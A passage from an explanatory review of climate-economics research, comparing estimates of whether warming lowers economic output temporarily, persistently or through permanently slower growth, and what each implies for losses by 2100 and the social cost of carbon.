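| 10 | −11% | +8% | −8% | −5% |
| 50 | −44% | +48% | −35% | −21% |
| 100 | −69% | +118% | −57% | −37% |

Without the warming, and with baseline growth of 2%, both countries would be about 7.2 times richer after a century. On the main curve, the hot country is only 2.3 times richer and the cold one almost 16 times. A level effect of the same initial size would leave the hot country about 1.2% below its baseline after both ten years and a hundred.

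One degree of warming seems unlikely to more than double a cold country's income, and the hot country's loss is doubtful too because it is calculated the same way. The lagged estimates are no more certain. The cold country's effect is −0.47 with a standard error of 0.67, so the data can't show whether it gains or loses. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out either a growth effect or a temporary level effect, but their projections assume that the slower growth lasts.

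### Why heat might slow growth

The case would be stronger with a good reason for hot years to do lasting damage. Investment is the simplest candidate. As in DICE, a poor year leaves less to invest, so the next year starts with less capital. In Burke and colleagues' model, output is proportional to the stock of productive resources, so the stock grows at

savings rate × output per unit of the stock − depreciation rate

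Heat lowers output per unit, and the stock grows more slowly for as long as the heat lasts.

The argument that lost investment slows growth permanently depends largely on output rising in proportion to capital. In the standard growth model that DICE uses, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. Lost investment then leaves the capital stock and output persistently lower, but growth returns to its old rate. The direct evidence on investment is mixed. Dell and colleagues found a fall in investment growth in poor countries that was not statistically significant, while Kopits and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Acevedo and others in which heat lowered investment for years.

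Heat may also reduce how much people learn. Dell and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of more than 150 studies in which heat had little effect on simple mental tasks but clearly impaired complex ones. Pupils who learn less in a hot year may start work with weaker skills, and so may each later cohort in a hotter climate. That would lower the skills of the workforce for decades, but it would slow growth permanently only if the shortfall kept widening.

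Dell and colleagues found that in poor countries, a year 1°C hotter raised the chance of an irregular change of leader, such as a coup, by 4.4 percentage points, roughly doubling the usual 4.5% annual chance. They found no effect on the start or end of armed conflicts, and they can't tell whether heat unsettles politics directly or by first hurting the economy. Either way, a coup can damage property rights and public administration for much longer than the heat lasts.

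The slowdown extends beyond farming. A hot year in a poor country lowered growth in farm output by 2.7 percentage points and in industrial output by 2.0. Part of the industrial loss may come from farmers having less to spend, and part from people working less in the heat. In US industries exposed to the weather, people worked 23% less on days above 37.7°C than on mild ones. These lost hours mostly reduce the level of output rather than its growth rate, since people go back to work when it cools.

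Of the ways heat could harm an economy, weakening research comes closest to a true growth effect. In Dell and colleagues' model, a country that fails to innovate in one year stays behind for good. But neither their study nor Burke and colleagues' measures research directly, and most poor countries import much of their technology. A country that misses a year of progress can often copy the techniques later, unless heat has also slowed research in the countries that invent them.

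### What the choice does to the cost of carbon

Whether the losses from hot years last has a large effect on climate policy. Moore and Diaz put the social cost of carbon at $220 a tonne if warming affects growth and $33 if it affects only the level of output. Bilal and Stock note that both figures rest on estimates by Dell and colleagues. Moore and Diaz built those estimates into the DICE model so that warming could slow productivity growth or wear out capital faster.

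The nearly sevenfold gap comes from how long each tonne does harm. Carbon dioxide emitted today raises temperatures for centuries, and under a growth effect, the damage done in 2040 still lowers output in 2140, along with the damage from the century in between.

Moore and Diaz give a range of about $70 to $400 around the $220 estimate, according to Skeptical Science, and Moore told the site that the central figure already assumes fairly rapid and effective adaptation. The best policy in their model ends emissions soon enough to keep warming below 2°C, but it cuts emissions much more slowly if countries become less sensitive to heat as they develop. Diaz cautions in a Stanford announcement, *Social cost of climate change too low, scientists say* (2015), that the model does not allow for emissions cuts slowing growth too, so cuts rapid enough to stay below 2°C may not be economically optimal.

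None of this is evidence that growth effects exist. Moore and Diaz measured what follows if they do.

### Which days get hotter

Annual average temperatures hide the individual days that cause damage. Most projections add a country's expected warming, say 2°C, to every day of the year, but some seasons warm faster than others. In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (November 2026), Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner use unexpected weather in 1,659 regions within countries to estimate how growth responds to daily temperatures, then apply the result to daily climate projections.

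Accounting for the real pattern of warming lowers estimated yearly growth in the middle of this century by a further 0.052 percentage points (range 0.015 to 0.088). This adds about 16% to the damage estimated by the usual method, for an implied total of nearly 0.4 points a year. If growth stayed that much lower for 50 years, output would be about 17% below the baseline.

The usual method understates the damage in northern mid-latitudes, where summers are warming faster than the year as a whole, and overstates it at high latitudes, where winters warm faster. Worldwide, the error disappears if researchers add the right amount of warming to each month, so they don't need the exact warming for each day. This correction is useful but fairly small. It improves the estimate of the yearly loss but doesn't show how long the loss lasts.

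### Harm from change instead of heat

Kahn, Mohaddes and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Change*, object to using the level of temperature in these regressions. Temperatures trended upwards in 169 of their 174 countries between 1960 and 2014. An equation that ties growth to the level of temperature therefore implies a trend in growth, which does not appear in the data. Burke and colleagues' country-specific curves remove much of this problem from the estimation, but it returns in the projections, where each further degree keeps lowering growth.

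Kahn and colleagues assume instead that people get used to the climate they have, so the pace of warming matters more for growth than how hot a country is. They measure how far each country's temperature departs from its norm, a moving average of its own past temperatures, usually over 30 years. If a country warms by one degree and stays there, the departure shrinks as the warmer years enter the average, and after 30 years both the departure and the drag on growth are gone. If the country keeps warming, the norm keeps lagging behind and the drag continues.

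"Long-Term Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Change: A Cross-Country Analysis" (Kahn et al., 2021) finds that when temperature rises above its norm by 0.01°C a year, growth falls by 0.0543 percentage points a year, in rich and poor countries and in hot and cold ones. The paper also corrects for a bias that earlier studies ignored, which arises because economic growth produces emissions that affect later temperatures. Under RCP8.5, it projects that output per person will be 7.22% lower worldwide by 2100, and 10.5% lower in the United States.

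Kahn and colleagues measure their 7.22% loss against a world in which each country keeps warming at its 1960–2014 pace. Burke and colleagues' 23% counts all further warming, so part of the gap between the two estimates comes from the different baselines. Kahn and colleagues also assume a 30-year norm. Losses are smaller with a 20-year norm, which means faster adaptation, and larger with a 40-year norm. Kopits and colleagues note that the measured sensitivity to temperature grew over the period, whereas steady adaptation should have reduced it.

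The most recent work in this line is *Macroeconomic Consequences of Sustained Warming* (Centorrino, Massetti and colleagues, 2026), which covers 195 countries from 1960 to 2022. It lets the response to warming differ by country, whereas Kahn and colleagues estimated a common response. It finds nearly the same effect, with growth falling by 0.05 percentage points a year for each 0.01°C of sustained yearly warming above the norm. Three of its authors also worked on the earlier paper, so it is better read as an extension than as an independent check. Allowing for differences between countries matters a good deal, since a common response gives an effect of only about 0.03 points.

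Centorrino and colleagues find that no country is immune to slower growth from warming, not even rich or cold ones. The slowdowns are persistent but not permanent. Losses accumulate while temperatures keep rising, and their size depends on how quickly a country adapts.

On its current path, the world would go from 1.4°C of warming now to 2.8°C in 2100, a rise of just under 0.02°C a year. At Centorrino and colleagues' rate, that would take just under 0.1 percentage points off yearly growth. By a rough calculation, the loss by 2100 would be about 7% of output, or a little under four years of growth at 2%. That is more than twice the loss in DICE and about half of what Burke and colleagues' method gives for the same warming. The loss in most countries would be somewhat higher, because land warms faster than the oceans.

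## The case that global temperature does far more harm than local temperature

Panel regressions with year effects can't detect harm that a hot year does to every country at once. To measure that harm, Bilal and Känzig relate output to global temperature in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026). They estimate that a lasting 1°C rise in global temperature lowers world output per person by more than 20%. Using the same methods, they estimate that a lasting 1°C rise in a country's own temperature lowers output by only about 3%.

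### Extracting a global temperature shock

Bilal and Känzig use two datasets. One covers 43 countries from 1860 to 2019. The other covers 173 countries from 1960 to 2019 and comes from the Penn World Tables, a standard collection of national accounts. It includes more poor countries and has better weather records.

Output and temperature have both risen for most of this time, so a simple comparison would show a correlation even if neither affected the other. Bilal and Känzig therefore work with temperature shocks. They predict each year's global temperature from temperatures at least two years earlier and treat the error in the prediction as the shock. For the shorter dataset, the formula is

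shockₜ = *T*ₜ − (*a* + *b*₁*T*ₜ₋₂ + *b*₂*T*ₜ₋₃ + *b*₃*T*ₜ₋₄)

The shocks have mostly natural causes. El Niño returns every two to seven years, large volcanic eruptions cool the planet for up to two years, and the solar cycle can warm it by as much as 0.1°C. Emissions vary with the economy, but a typical yearly change in emissions moves global temperature by only about 0.005°C. Bilal and Känzig also found that past output, population, commodity prices and interest rates could not predict the shocks.

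### Ten years of output after a shock

The next step is a set of eleven regressions, one for the year of the shock and one for each of the ten years after it:

log output in year *t*+*h* − log output in year *t*−1 = *a*ₕ + θₕ × shockₜ + controls

θₕ is the effect on output *h* years after the shock. Economists call this method a local projection. Its advantage is that it measures the effect in each later year directly, so researchers don't have to assume how the first year's loss develops. The controls include recent growth, earlier shocks, world recessions, commodity prices, US interest rates and regional trends.

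Output falls by 2 to 3% in the year of a 1°C shock, and the loss builds for several more years.

| | 173 countries, 1960–2019 | 43 countries, 1860–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss after a 1°C shock | 14%, after six years | 18%, after five years |
| 95% confidence interval | 6 to 22% | 6 to 30% |
| Loss from a lasting 1°C rise | 22% | 34% |

Ten years after the shock, output has not fully recovered, and temperature is still nearly 0.5°C above its old path. The 14% loss is therefore the combined result of several warm years. If the planet had cooled again after one year, the loss would have peaked at just over 5%, about five years later.

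To estimate the effect of a lasting degree of warming, Bilal and Känzig add up the output losses over the ten years and divide by the sum of the extra warmth. For example, if output averaged 11% below its path while temperature averaged half a degree above its own path, the loss per lasting degree would be 22%. This is much larger than the 5% loss from a single warm year because each year's delayed damage adds to the damage from earlier years.

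An earlier abstract of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* gave a loss of 12% per degree, a figure people still cite. It matches the largest loss the authors now report when they use world output as a single series, so it appears to be the loss from a temporary shock.

### Why comparisons between countries miss it

Global temperature has the same value for every country in a given year, so a researcher who includes year effects cannot estimate its effect. If a warm year lowers output by 2% in every country, the year effect absorbs the whole 2%.

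Bilal and Känzig leave out year effects and control for the state of the world economy instead. To check whether this choice explains their result, they use the same method to estimate the effect of each country's own temperature, with and without year effects. In both cases, a local shock of 1°C lowers output by about 1% after four years, which is close to earlier findings and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap between the global and local estimates is statistically significant from the third to the eighth year.

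Global and local temperature shocks have a correlation of only 0.31, so a country often has a cool year while the planet has a warm one.

### Oceans and extreme weather

A hot year in France depends partly on where the wind came from, while a hot year for the planet usually means warm oceans, which put more moisture into the air and change rainfall and storms in distant places. Bilal and Känzig therefore looked at how often countries had extreme weather after global and local temperature shocks.

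After a global shock of 1°C, extreme heat becomes about five times as frequent and drought 15% more frequent. Extreme rainfall rises by more than 50% and extreme wind by nearly 40%. Local shocks bring much smaller increases in extreme heat and drought, and no significant change in extreme rainfall or wind.

They then estimated that the extra heat lowers output by 2% at its worst, drought by 1.5%, rain by 0.5% and wind by 0.4%. When they combine these with the direct effect of local temperature and allow for extremes persisting after a shock, the largest loss is just over 6%. Over ten years, these effects account for about half the damage from a global shock. The unexplained half could reflect types of harm that the four weather indices don't capture, or the global estimate could be too high.

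Ocean temperature affects output at least as much as global temperature does, and land temperature affects it less, though both estimates are noisy. Trade explains little of the gap between the effects of global and local temperature. When a country's trading partners have a hot year, its own output falls moderately and recovers after about five years.

The damage is also more evenly spread than in Burke and colleagues' results, in which cold countries gain from warming. Losses are largest, close to 20%, in regions such as Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Europe and North America lose about 10%, although those estimates are imprecise.

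### From a shock to a century of warming

Bilal and Känzig project losses to 2100 with a growth model much like the one in DICE, except that productivity depends on the temperatures of many earlier years as well as the current one. A single year that is 1°C warmer lowers productivity by up to 4% two years later, and the effect then fades over about a decade.

In this model, the harm from each warm year eventually fades, so lasting warming has a persistent effect but not a growth effect. Bilal and Känzig assume this, and they found no significant evidence of growth effects in their data. The very large losses they estimate therefore do not depend on assuming that heat slows growth forever.

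In their main scenario, the world warms by another 2°C between 2024 and 2100. Output per person is 28% below the counterfactual baseline in 2050 and 53% below it in 2100, with a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 77%. Productivity is 40% lower in 2100, and the rest of the output loss comes from capital, which is 51% lower. Calibrating the model to the longer dataset raises the output loss in 2100 to 61%.

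Bilal and Känzig estimate the social cost of carbon at $1,207 a tonne, with an interval of $399 to $2,015, when they calibrate their model to global temperature shocks. When they calibrate the same model to local temperature shocks, it is $149. They put the average cost of cutting emissions at about $80 a tonne. Under the global estimate, the harm a tonne does to the United States alone exceeds that cost, so the country would gain from cutting emissions even if no other country did.

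### What a 53% loss means for progress

The table applies Bilal and Känzig's estimates to a baseline in which income per person grows by 2% a year.

| Loss in 2100 | Income in 2100, relative to 2024 | Average yearly growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 times | 2.0% | none |
| 29% (low end of interval) | 3.2 times | 1.5% | 17 years |
| 53% (central estimate) | 2.1 times | 1.0% | 38 years |
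| 77% (high end of interval) | about the same | close to zero | 74 years |

On the central estimate, people in 2100 would still be about twice as rich as people are now, but warming would have halved the average growth rate in the meantime. Growth would average about 0.7% a year until 2050, when the loss would reach 28%, and about 1.1% a year afterwards.

The scenario is hotter than current projections. Bilal and Känzig assume the world has already warmed by about 1°C, so another 2°C gives 3°C in 2100. The UN puts warming so far at about 1.4°C, which would make the total 3.4°C. If warming instead reaches the 2.8°C that UNEP projects under current policies, Bilal and Känzig's estimates imply a loss of roughly 40%. Income in 2100 would then be about 2.7 times today's, after average growth of 1.3% a year. These figures are rough, but the loss is still far larger than the 2.7% in DICE.

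### The growth that warming may already have cost

If one degree of warming cuts output by more than 20%, past warming should already have done great harm. Bilal and Känzig accept this, and estimate that world output per person would be more than 20% higher today if the planet had not warmed between 1960 and 2019. In one of their detailed calculations the gain is 25%, or about eleven years of growth at 2%.

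They argue that nobody noticed the damage because the warming came in small steps. A 25% gap in output over 59 years takes an average of just under 0.4 percentage points off yearly growth, while world growth varies by about 1.5 points from year to year. The annual loss increased over time, however, and by 2019 it had reached about a third of normal growth. Some of the harm has yet to arrive, so even if warming had stopped in 2019, output in 2040 would be 32% lower than it would have been without the warming.

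This calculation applies the same damage function to past temperatures, so it shows what the estimate implies but is not separate evidence for it. It makes the claim easier to test, because a loss this large should show up in past growth as well as in projections for 2100.

### Adding global weather to older models

Neal, Newell and Pitman (2025), in *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming*, reach a similar conclusion, starting instead from three existing models of how weather affects growth. They estimated each model with data for 169 countries from 1962 to 2022, then again with average global temperature and rainfall added. Their projections compare output in 2100 under a very high-emissions scenario, SSP5-8.5, with output under a low-emissions scenario, SSP1-2.6.

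| Model | Loss with local weather only | Loss with global weather added |
|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues | 28% | 86% |
| Kahn and colleagues | 4% | 19% |
| Kotz and colleagues | 11% | 40% |

The average loss across the models rises from about 11% to about 40%. These losses are measured against a low-emissions world that also warms somewhat, so they would be larger against a baseline without further warming. According to The Daily Climate's *Global economic losses from climate change may be far worse than predicted*, the projected loss at 2°C of warming is 16%, compared with 1.4% in earlier estimates.

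Including global weather also eliminates the gains projected for some countries. In Burke and colleagues' model with only local weather, projected effects range from an 82% loss in Mauritania to a 139% gain in Greenland. With global weather added, every country loses at least 43%. When Neal and colleagues put a damage function based on the new results into DICE, the amount of warming with the best balance of costs and benefits falls from 2.7°C to 1.7°C.

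Neal and colleagues suspect that trade is the reason. In most years, a country with a failed harvest can import food from places where the weather was good. When the whole planet has a hot year, many countries have bad harvests together, prices rise everywhere, and imports no longer make up for the loss. They have not tested this idea. Bilal and Känzig's finding that shocks to trading partners explain little counts against the simplest version of it, although their test doesn't directly address a year in which nearly every supplier has a bad harvest.

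These results support Bilal and Känzig less strongly than one might expect from the similar numbers, partly because both teams rely on much the same record of global temperature since about 1960. The equations of Neal and colleagues allow for each country's own trend but include no measure of world recessions or oil prices. One of their three models also follows the method of the Kotz and colleagues study that *Nature* retracted, though with different economic data. The model based on Kahn and colleagues gives the smallest loss because it assumes that people eventually adapt to any new climate.

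### Scaling small shocks up to whole degrees

No year in either dataset was close to a full degree warmer than predicted. Typical shocks are 0.1 to 0.2°C, and the largest are about 0.3°C. A 0.1°C shock lowers output by about 1.4% after six years, or about eight months of growth. The estimate for a full degree is this effect multiplied by ten.

Breakthrough Journal's *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus* urges extreme scepticism, partly because nobody had found such an effect before, even though global temperature is easy to compare with global output. Bilal and Känzig give two reasons why earlier researchers could have missed it. The few earlier studies of this kind used land temperatures, which leave out the oceans. They also concentrated on differences between countries, on spillovers or on effects in the same year, whereas the largest losses come five or six years after a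 shock.

They reply that estimates from local temperature also assume that damage scales in proportion to warming. They also compared small shocks with large ones and found roughly similar effects per degree, and warm shocks did at least as much harm as their main estimates imply. But in the shorter dataset, the "large" shocks are the top tenth, about six years. This comparison can show that the effect is roughly proportional up to 0.3°C, but not that it stays proportional up to 2°C.

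Bilal and Känzig point out that tipping points would make the true loss larger than their estimate, and that costly adaptation on a new scale would make it smaller. They find similar effects in earlier and later periods, which suggests that people have not adapted much so far. Their growth model lets people change how much they save as the climate warms, but not where they live or what they produce.

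### El Niño and other routes to lower output

El Niño warms the planet and shifts rainfall across much of the tropics. If output falls after an El Niño because of those shifts, a regression on global temperature will attribute the loss to warming. A similar amount of warming from greenhouse gases might not cause the same droughts and floods.

In *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, Curtin and Burgess (2026) replicate Bilal and Känzig's study and two others to argue that historical data cannot settle how much warming costs. In a thread about the paper, Curtin says that Bilal and Känzig must assume that temperature shocks affect output only through temperature. Their method treats 0.1°C from El Niño, the solar cycle or greenhouse gases as equivalent. Curtin and Burgess find that accounting for El Niño changes the results from the shorter dataset, which Bilal and Känzig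 use for their main damage function. According to Pielke, in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, those results also depend on the period studied and on whether each decade has its own constant.

Bilal and Känzig had already tested this objection by adding an index of El Niño conditions to their regressions, and the results for both datasets stayed close to the main estimates. Controlling for volcanic eruptions made almost no difference either. Neal and colleagues report that their results also hold with several El Niño indices.

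The two teams therefore disagree about what the same sixty years of data show. The answer probably depends on how researchers remove El Niño's influence, since its effects on temperature and weather differ from one event to the next and a single index may miss part of them. The finding about oceans doesn't settle the matter. El Niño is itself a warming of the ocean, so we would expect ocean temperature to matter most under either Bilal and Känzig's explanation or their critics'.

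Curtin says that the results from the longer dataset hold up better, but that the dataset omits many of the countries most sensitive to climate. Its larger estimate is puzzling because Bilal and Känzig themselves find that hot and poor countries suffer most, so a sample with fewer of them should show a smaller loss. The intervals for the two datasets overlap widely, so the difference may be due to chance.

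The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, objects that a single relationship between global temperature and output hides differences in how exposed places are and how well they can adapt. That limits what we can infer from the estimate about any one country, but it is not a reason to think the world total is wrong.

### One global temperature a year

The shorter dataset has thousands of country-level observations but only about 60 values of global temperature, one for each year. The longer dataset has about 160, and in either one a shock that lasts two years does not provide two independent tests. If a few warm years happened to come before recessions with other causes, the estimated harm from warmth would wrongly include those recessions.

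Other events could explain some of the economic losses that followed global temperature shocks. A large warm shock in 1977 came just before the second oil crisis and the sharp rise in US interest rates that followed, and another in 1940 came six years before the economic contraction at the end of the Second World War. Kopits and colleagues left Bilal and Känzig's work out of their synthesis of damage to the United States because this kind of method makes it harder to control for other things that change over time.

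In reply, Bilal and Känzig control for recessions and oil prices, and leaving out the recession controls makes the estimated loss smaller, if anything. When they removed one year's shock at a time, the largest estimated loss was always close to 10% or more. Splitting the data into shorter periods gave similar results, though they acknowledge that in the shorter dataset this depends on the economic controls. These checks make it unlikely that any single year produced the result, but they can't rule out a coincidence spread over several years, which is the greater risk in a sample of 60.

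For their most useful check, they calculate for each country the average temperature of all other countries, giving nearby ones more weight. Because this average differs from country to country, they can restore the year effects, which remove every shock that hit the whole world equally. A 1°C shock to the surrounding region still lowers a country's output by more than 5% at the worst point, compared with about 1% for a shock to its own temperature.

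World recessions can't easily explain that result, so it is good evidence that estimates based on local temperature understate the harm from warming. But it doesn't confirm the full 14%, because the rest of that estimate depends on the single series of global temperatures, which can't be checked in the same way.

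## Do losses keep compounding, or do economies return to their old growth rate?

Losses keep compounding in Burke and colleagues' projections, but in DICE and in Bilal and Känzig's model they eventually stop increasing once the temperature stops rising. A few decades of output data fit either pattern. Several teams have therefore turned to growth theory, which gives reasons why a country that falls behind might not keep falling further behind.

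### Technology from home and abroad

The most fully worked-out reason concerns where countries get their technology. Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025), in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, use a model in which each country builds partly on its own past techniques and partly on the technology frontier. The main equation is

*Q*ᵢₜ ∝ μᵢₜ × (*Q*ᵢₜ₋₁)^(1−ω) × (*Q\**ₜ₋₁)^ω

where ∝ means "is proportional to". *Q*ᵢₜ is the efficiency with which country *i* produces in year *t*, and income per person rises in proportion to it. *Q\** is efficiency at the frontier. μ measures how well the country adopts and develops new techniques that year, and heat does its damage by lowering μ. ω lies between 0 and 1 and gives the weight of the frontier in what the country builds on.

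Suppose a hotter climate lowers μ by 1% permanently while the frontier advances as before.

- If ω = 1, the country starts each year from the frontier, so last year's shortfall doesn't carry over. Output stays 1% below the counterfactual baseline, which is a level effect.
- If ω = 0, the country builds only on its own past. Each year it starts from a base that is already too low and loses another 1%, which is a growth effect.
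- If ω is between 0 and 1, part of the shortfall carries over. The loss builds for years, but the further the country falls behind, the more it gains from borrowing, until that gain offsets the yearly damage. Growth then returns to the frontier's rate, so this is a persistent effect.

When ω is between 0 and 1, income relative to the frontier settles at a level proportional to μ^(1/ω). At ω = 0.08 the exponent is 12.5, so a 1% fall in μ eventually lowers income by about 12%. The table shows the effect of the same 1% fall over a century. Its two middle columns use values that Nath and colleagues estimate.

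| Years after the change | ω = 1 | ω = 0.21 | ω = 0.08 | ω = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1% | −1% | −1% | −1% |
| 10 | −1% | −4% | −7% | −10% |
| 50 | −1% | −5% | −12% | −39% |
| 100 | −1% | −5% | −12% | −63% |

ω also determines how long a single bad year matters. After one year of lower μ, a country with ω = 1 recovers at once and a country with ω = 0 never does. With ω = 0.08, the country makes up 8% of the remaining gap each year, so half of it is still there after about eight years. Historical records consist mostly of single hot years, and this link lets researchers use them to learn about lasting warming.

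### Do countries' growth rates stay together?

In this model, losses in a single country compound forever only if ω is zero. Nath and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that ω is not zero.

Among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, those with more workers take out many more US patents, but their productivity grows no faster. If each country's productivity growth depended only on its own inventions, it should be faster in the most inventive countries.

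They also compare each country's productivity with the world average from 1960 to 2019. Depending on the method, 53 to 70% of countries have a productivity level that differs reliably from the average, but only 2 to 9% have a growth rate that does. Their test would flag about 5% of countries by chance alone. So many countries stay poor for decades, but very few grow unusually slowly for that long.

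They estimate ω, which sets how much a country's technology depends on the frontier, from the productivity histories without using temperature data. A country's technology in one year depends about 93% on its own technology the year before and 7% on the frontier. The frontier's influence is weak, but it is enough to stop countries' productivity levels from diverging indefinitely.

Average temperature shows the same pattern. In 2019, income per person was about 8% lower for each extra degree of average temperature, similar to what Dell and colleagues found for 2000. But average growth between 1970 and 2019 was only 0.025 percentage points a year lower per degree, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. At that rate, a country 10°C hotter than another would still grow 0.25 percentage points a year more slowly. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against the huge divergence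 that Burke and colleagues project, but weaker evidence against a small, lasting reduction in growth.

Hot countries have also had centuries to adapt to their climates. Their record shows that a steady hot climate doesn't slow growth much, but new warming could do more harm while people adjust.

### What happens after a hot year

Nath and colleagues then estimate how output responds to heat, using data on income per person from 1960 to 2019. Like Bilal and Känzig, they measure temperature shocks and follow output for ten years afterwards. But they use each country's own temperature, and they let the effect depend on how hot the country usually is.

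They argue that leaving out past temperatures can make a level effect look like a growth effect. They simulated 150 countries over 60 years, with heat lowering output for only one year. A regression without past temperatures showed slower growth in hot years but missed the rebound, so a projection from it would have shown compounding losses that the simulated economies did not have. The rebound appeared once they included past temperatures and past growth.

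They then added one or two years of past temperatures to a simplified version of Burke and colleagues' regression, and the estimated harm to hot countries shrank. In the original study, adding five years had raised the projected loss. The number of past years included affects the estimate, but not always in the same direction.

In a country with an average temperature of 25°C, such as India, a 1°C temperature shock lowers income per person by about 1.1% in the same year and 1.7% five years later. In a country at 5°C, such as Norway, the same shock raises income by 0.7%, and the gain is the same size five years later. The effect turns from positive to negative at about 13°C. When the regression includes year effects, income in both countries shows no sign of returning to its old path within ten years.

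Output stays low after a hot year partly because the country is still warmer than expected. In hot countries, about 35% of the extra warmth remains the next year, 20% after five years and 10% after ten. If the heat had ended after twelve months, the continued low output would suggest that one year of heat does permanent damage, and therefore that ω is zero.

To separate the two, Nath and colleagues divide the total output lost over ten years by the total extra warmth, as Bilal and Känzig do. They estimate that 1°C of lasting warming lowers income by about 5% in a country with an average temperature of 25°C and raises it by about 5% in a country at 5°C. When they replace the year effects with controls for world growth and US productivity, the loss is about 3% and the gain about 2%.

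They also look for the value of ω that best reproduces the response in hot countries. With year effects, the best value is 0.08, close to the 0.07 from the productivity histories. With the other controls it is 0.21, which implies that countries recover sooner. At 0.08, a lasting rise in temperature slows growth for well over a decade.

The agreement between 0.08 and 0.07 is encouraging, but the weather data are too imprecise to settle the question. By the tenth year, the margin of error is so wide that Nath and colleagues can't rule out ω = 0 from these data alone. Their case against permanent growth effects depends on the long record of countries growing at similar rates.

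### What the estimates imply for 2099

Nath and colleagues compare projected losses under three assumptions for RCP8.5, with 3.7°C of warming. For the level effect, they use only the loss in the year of a shock, and for the growth effect, they use Burke and colleagues' estimates. The ranges come from their two sets of controls.

| Change in output in 2099 | Level effect | Persistent effect | Growth effect |
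|---|---|---|---|
| World | −2% | −8 to −12% | −27% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −4 to −5% | −13 to −21% | −86% |
| Europe | +0.4% | +0.2 to +0.6% | +97% |

Nath and colleagues put the world loss at 8 to 13%, equivalent to a delay of about four to seven years at 2% growth. The loss includes slightly less than one percentage point for possible harm to the frontier, though they have no direct evidence of such harm.

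The choice of assumption matters much more for individual regions than for the world, because Europe's gains under a growth effect offset much of Africa's loss. At 2% growth, a 21% loss sets Sub-Saharan Africa back about 12 years, and an 86% loss sets it back about a century. Even with a persistent effect, the world total understates what most people would lose. The average loss is 10 to 16% when weighted by population instead of output.

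Nath and colleagues count the 3.7°C from 2010, when the world had already warmed by about 1°C. UNEP's projection of 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels is therefore closer to their milder 2°C scenario, in which the loss is 3.6 to 5.9%, or two to three years of growth.

These figures leave out any effect that arrives more than ten years after a shock. Nath and colleagues also project directly from their model, which lets losses keep building after that, and find a loss of 9 to 20% at 3.7°C. A 20% loss is equivalent to a delay of about 11 years, so the four-to-seven-year figure may be too low even if the model is right. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that the projections for the hottest places are also tenuous. About 35% of people now live in countries whose average temperature would rise above anything in the historical record.

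A persistent effect can be large. Nath and colleagues estimate that warming between the 1950s and the 2010s has reduced world output by only 0.4 to 0.8%. Bilal and Känzig estimate a loss of around a fifth over a similar period, mainly because they measure the effect of global temperature.

### Choosing equations by how well they forecast

Other researchers have tested for growth effects without relying on technology borrowing. Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton published the broadest comparison in 2021, covering 800 versions of the regression of output on temperature. They fitted each equation to part of the data and checked how well it predicted the rest. This method, called cross-validation, guards against equations that fit the past closely only because they have many adjustable terms.

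According to Bilal and Stock, equations with level effects forecast better than those with growth effects. Newell and colleagues also found only limited evidence that the effect of heat follows a curve, such as the one that peaks at 13°C. According to Nath and colleagues, the equation Newell's team preferred implies that several degrees of warming would reduce world output by 1 to 3%, equivalent to delaying growth by six to 18 months.

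Forecast accuracy is a sensible standard for choosing between equations, but it doesn't settle what happens over a century. Lowering annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point would hardly change a forecast of next year's growth, but the losses would compound over a century. Bilal and Stock also point out that the equations in this comparison assume that heat stops mattering after a few years, which cross-validation doesn't test.

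### Looking at productivity instead of output

Casey, Fried and Goode (2022), in *Projecting the Impact of Rising Temperatures*, explain why level and growth effects are hard to tell apart in output data. If heat causes a one-time 1% drop in productivity, output falls by 1% immediately and then, as in DICE, drifts further down for years because lower saving shrinks the capital stock. In the data, this looks like several years of slower growth, just as a true growth effect would.

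Productivity data can distinguish a level effect, where productivity drops once and then grows at its old rate, from a growth effect, where it keeps growing more slowly. Casey and colleagues therefore ran their regressions on productivity and found that temperature mostly affects its level, not its growth rate. Some versions of the regressions did show growth effects, but these were positive in some and negative in others.

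They project that warming under RCP8.5 would lower world output by 3.4% by 2100, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 6.7%. The central estimate is equivalent to delaying growth by less than two years. When they also allow growth effects, the central estimate becomes a gain of 14.9%, with an interval from a 56% loss to a 301% gain. That interval is so wide that the historical data give almost no information about growth effects that compound for decades.

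Casey and colleagues' model allows only an immediate drop in productivity or a permanent change in its growth, so it can't represent the temporary slowdown of 10 or 20 years that Nath and colleagues find. Productivity is also hard to measure. Statisticians calculate it as the part of output that capital and labour don't explain, so errors in measuring either one affect the productivity estimate.

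### Letting countries catch up

Standard growth theory gives another reason for recovery. Because each extra machine adds less output than the one before, a country with too little capital for its technology grows faster than usual, and a country with too much grows more slowly. Harding, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution of climate damages in convergence-consistent growth projections*, build this into the regression. Their starting point is

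growth = *g* − λ × (last year's income − last year's income on the long-run path)

where incomes are in logarithms, *g* is the long-run growth rate and λ is the speed at which a country returns to its path. For example, if λ is 0.05, a country 10% below its path grows about half a point faster than usual. A lasting rise in temperature could lower the path or lower *g*. To distinguish the two, Harding and colleagues include both the change in temperature and its level. They find no evidence that the level of temperature has a lasting effect on growth.

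Harding and colleagues kept their data and methods close to those of Burke and colleagues, so the comparison isolates the effect of catch-up growth. Allowing for catch-up barely changes the estimated short-run effect of heat, but it greatly changes projections, because without it every temporary slowdown becomes permanent. Harding and colleagues project a loss of about 8.5% of world income in 2100 under RCP8.5, compared with about 20% for Burke and colleagues. In their 2023 working paper, *Climate Damages in Convergence-Consistent Growth Projections*, they estimated a loss of 6%.

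The projected gap between rich and poor countries changes even more. Harding and colleagues measure it with the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. Warming raises inequality between countries by 118% in Burke and colleagues' projection, but by less than 8% when the projection allows for catching up.

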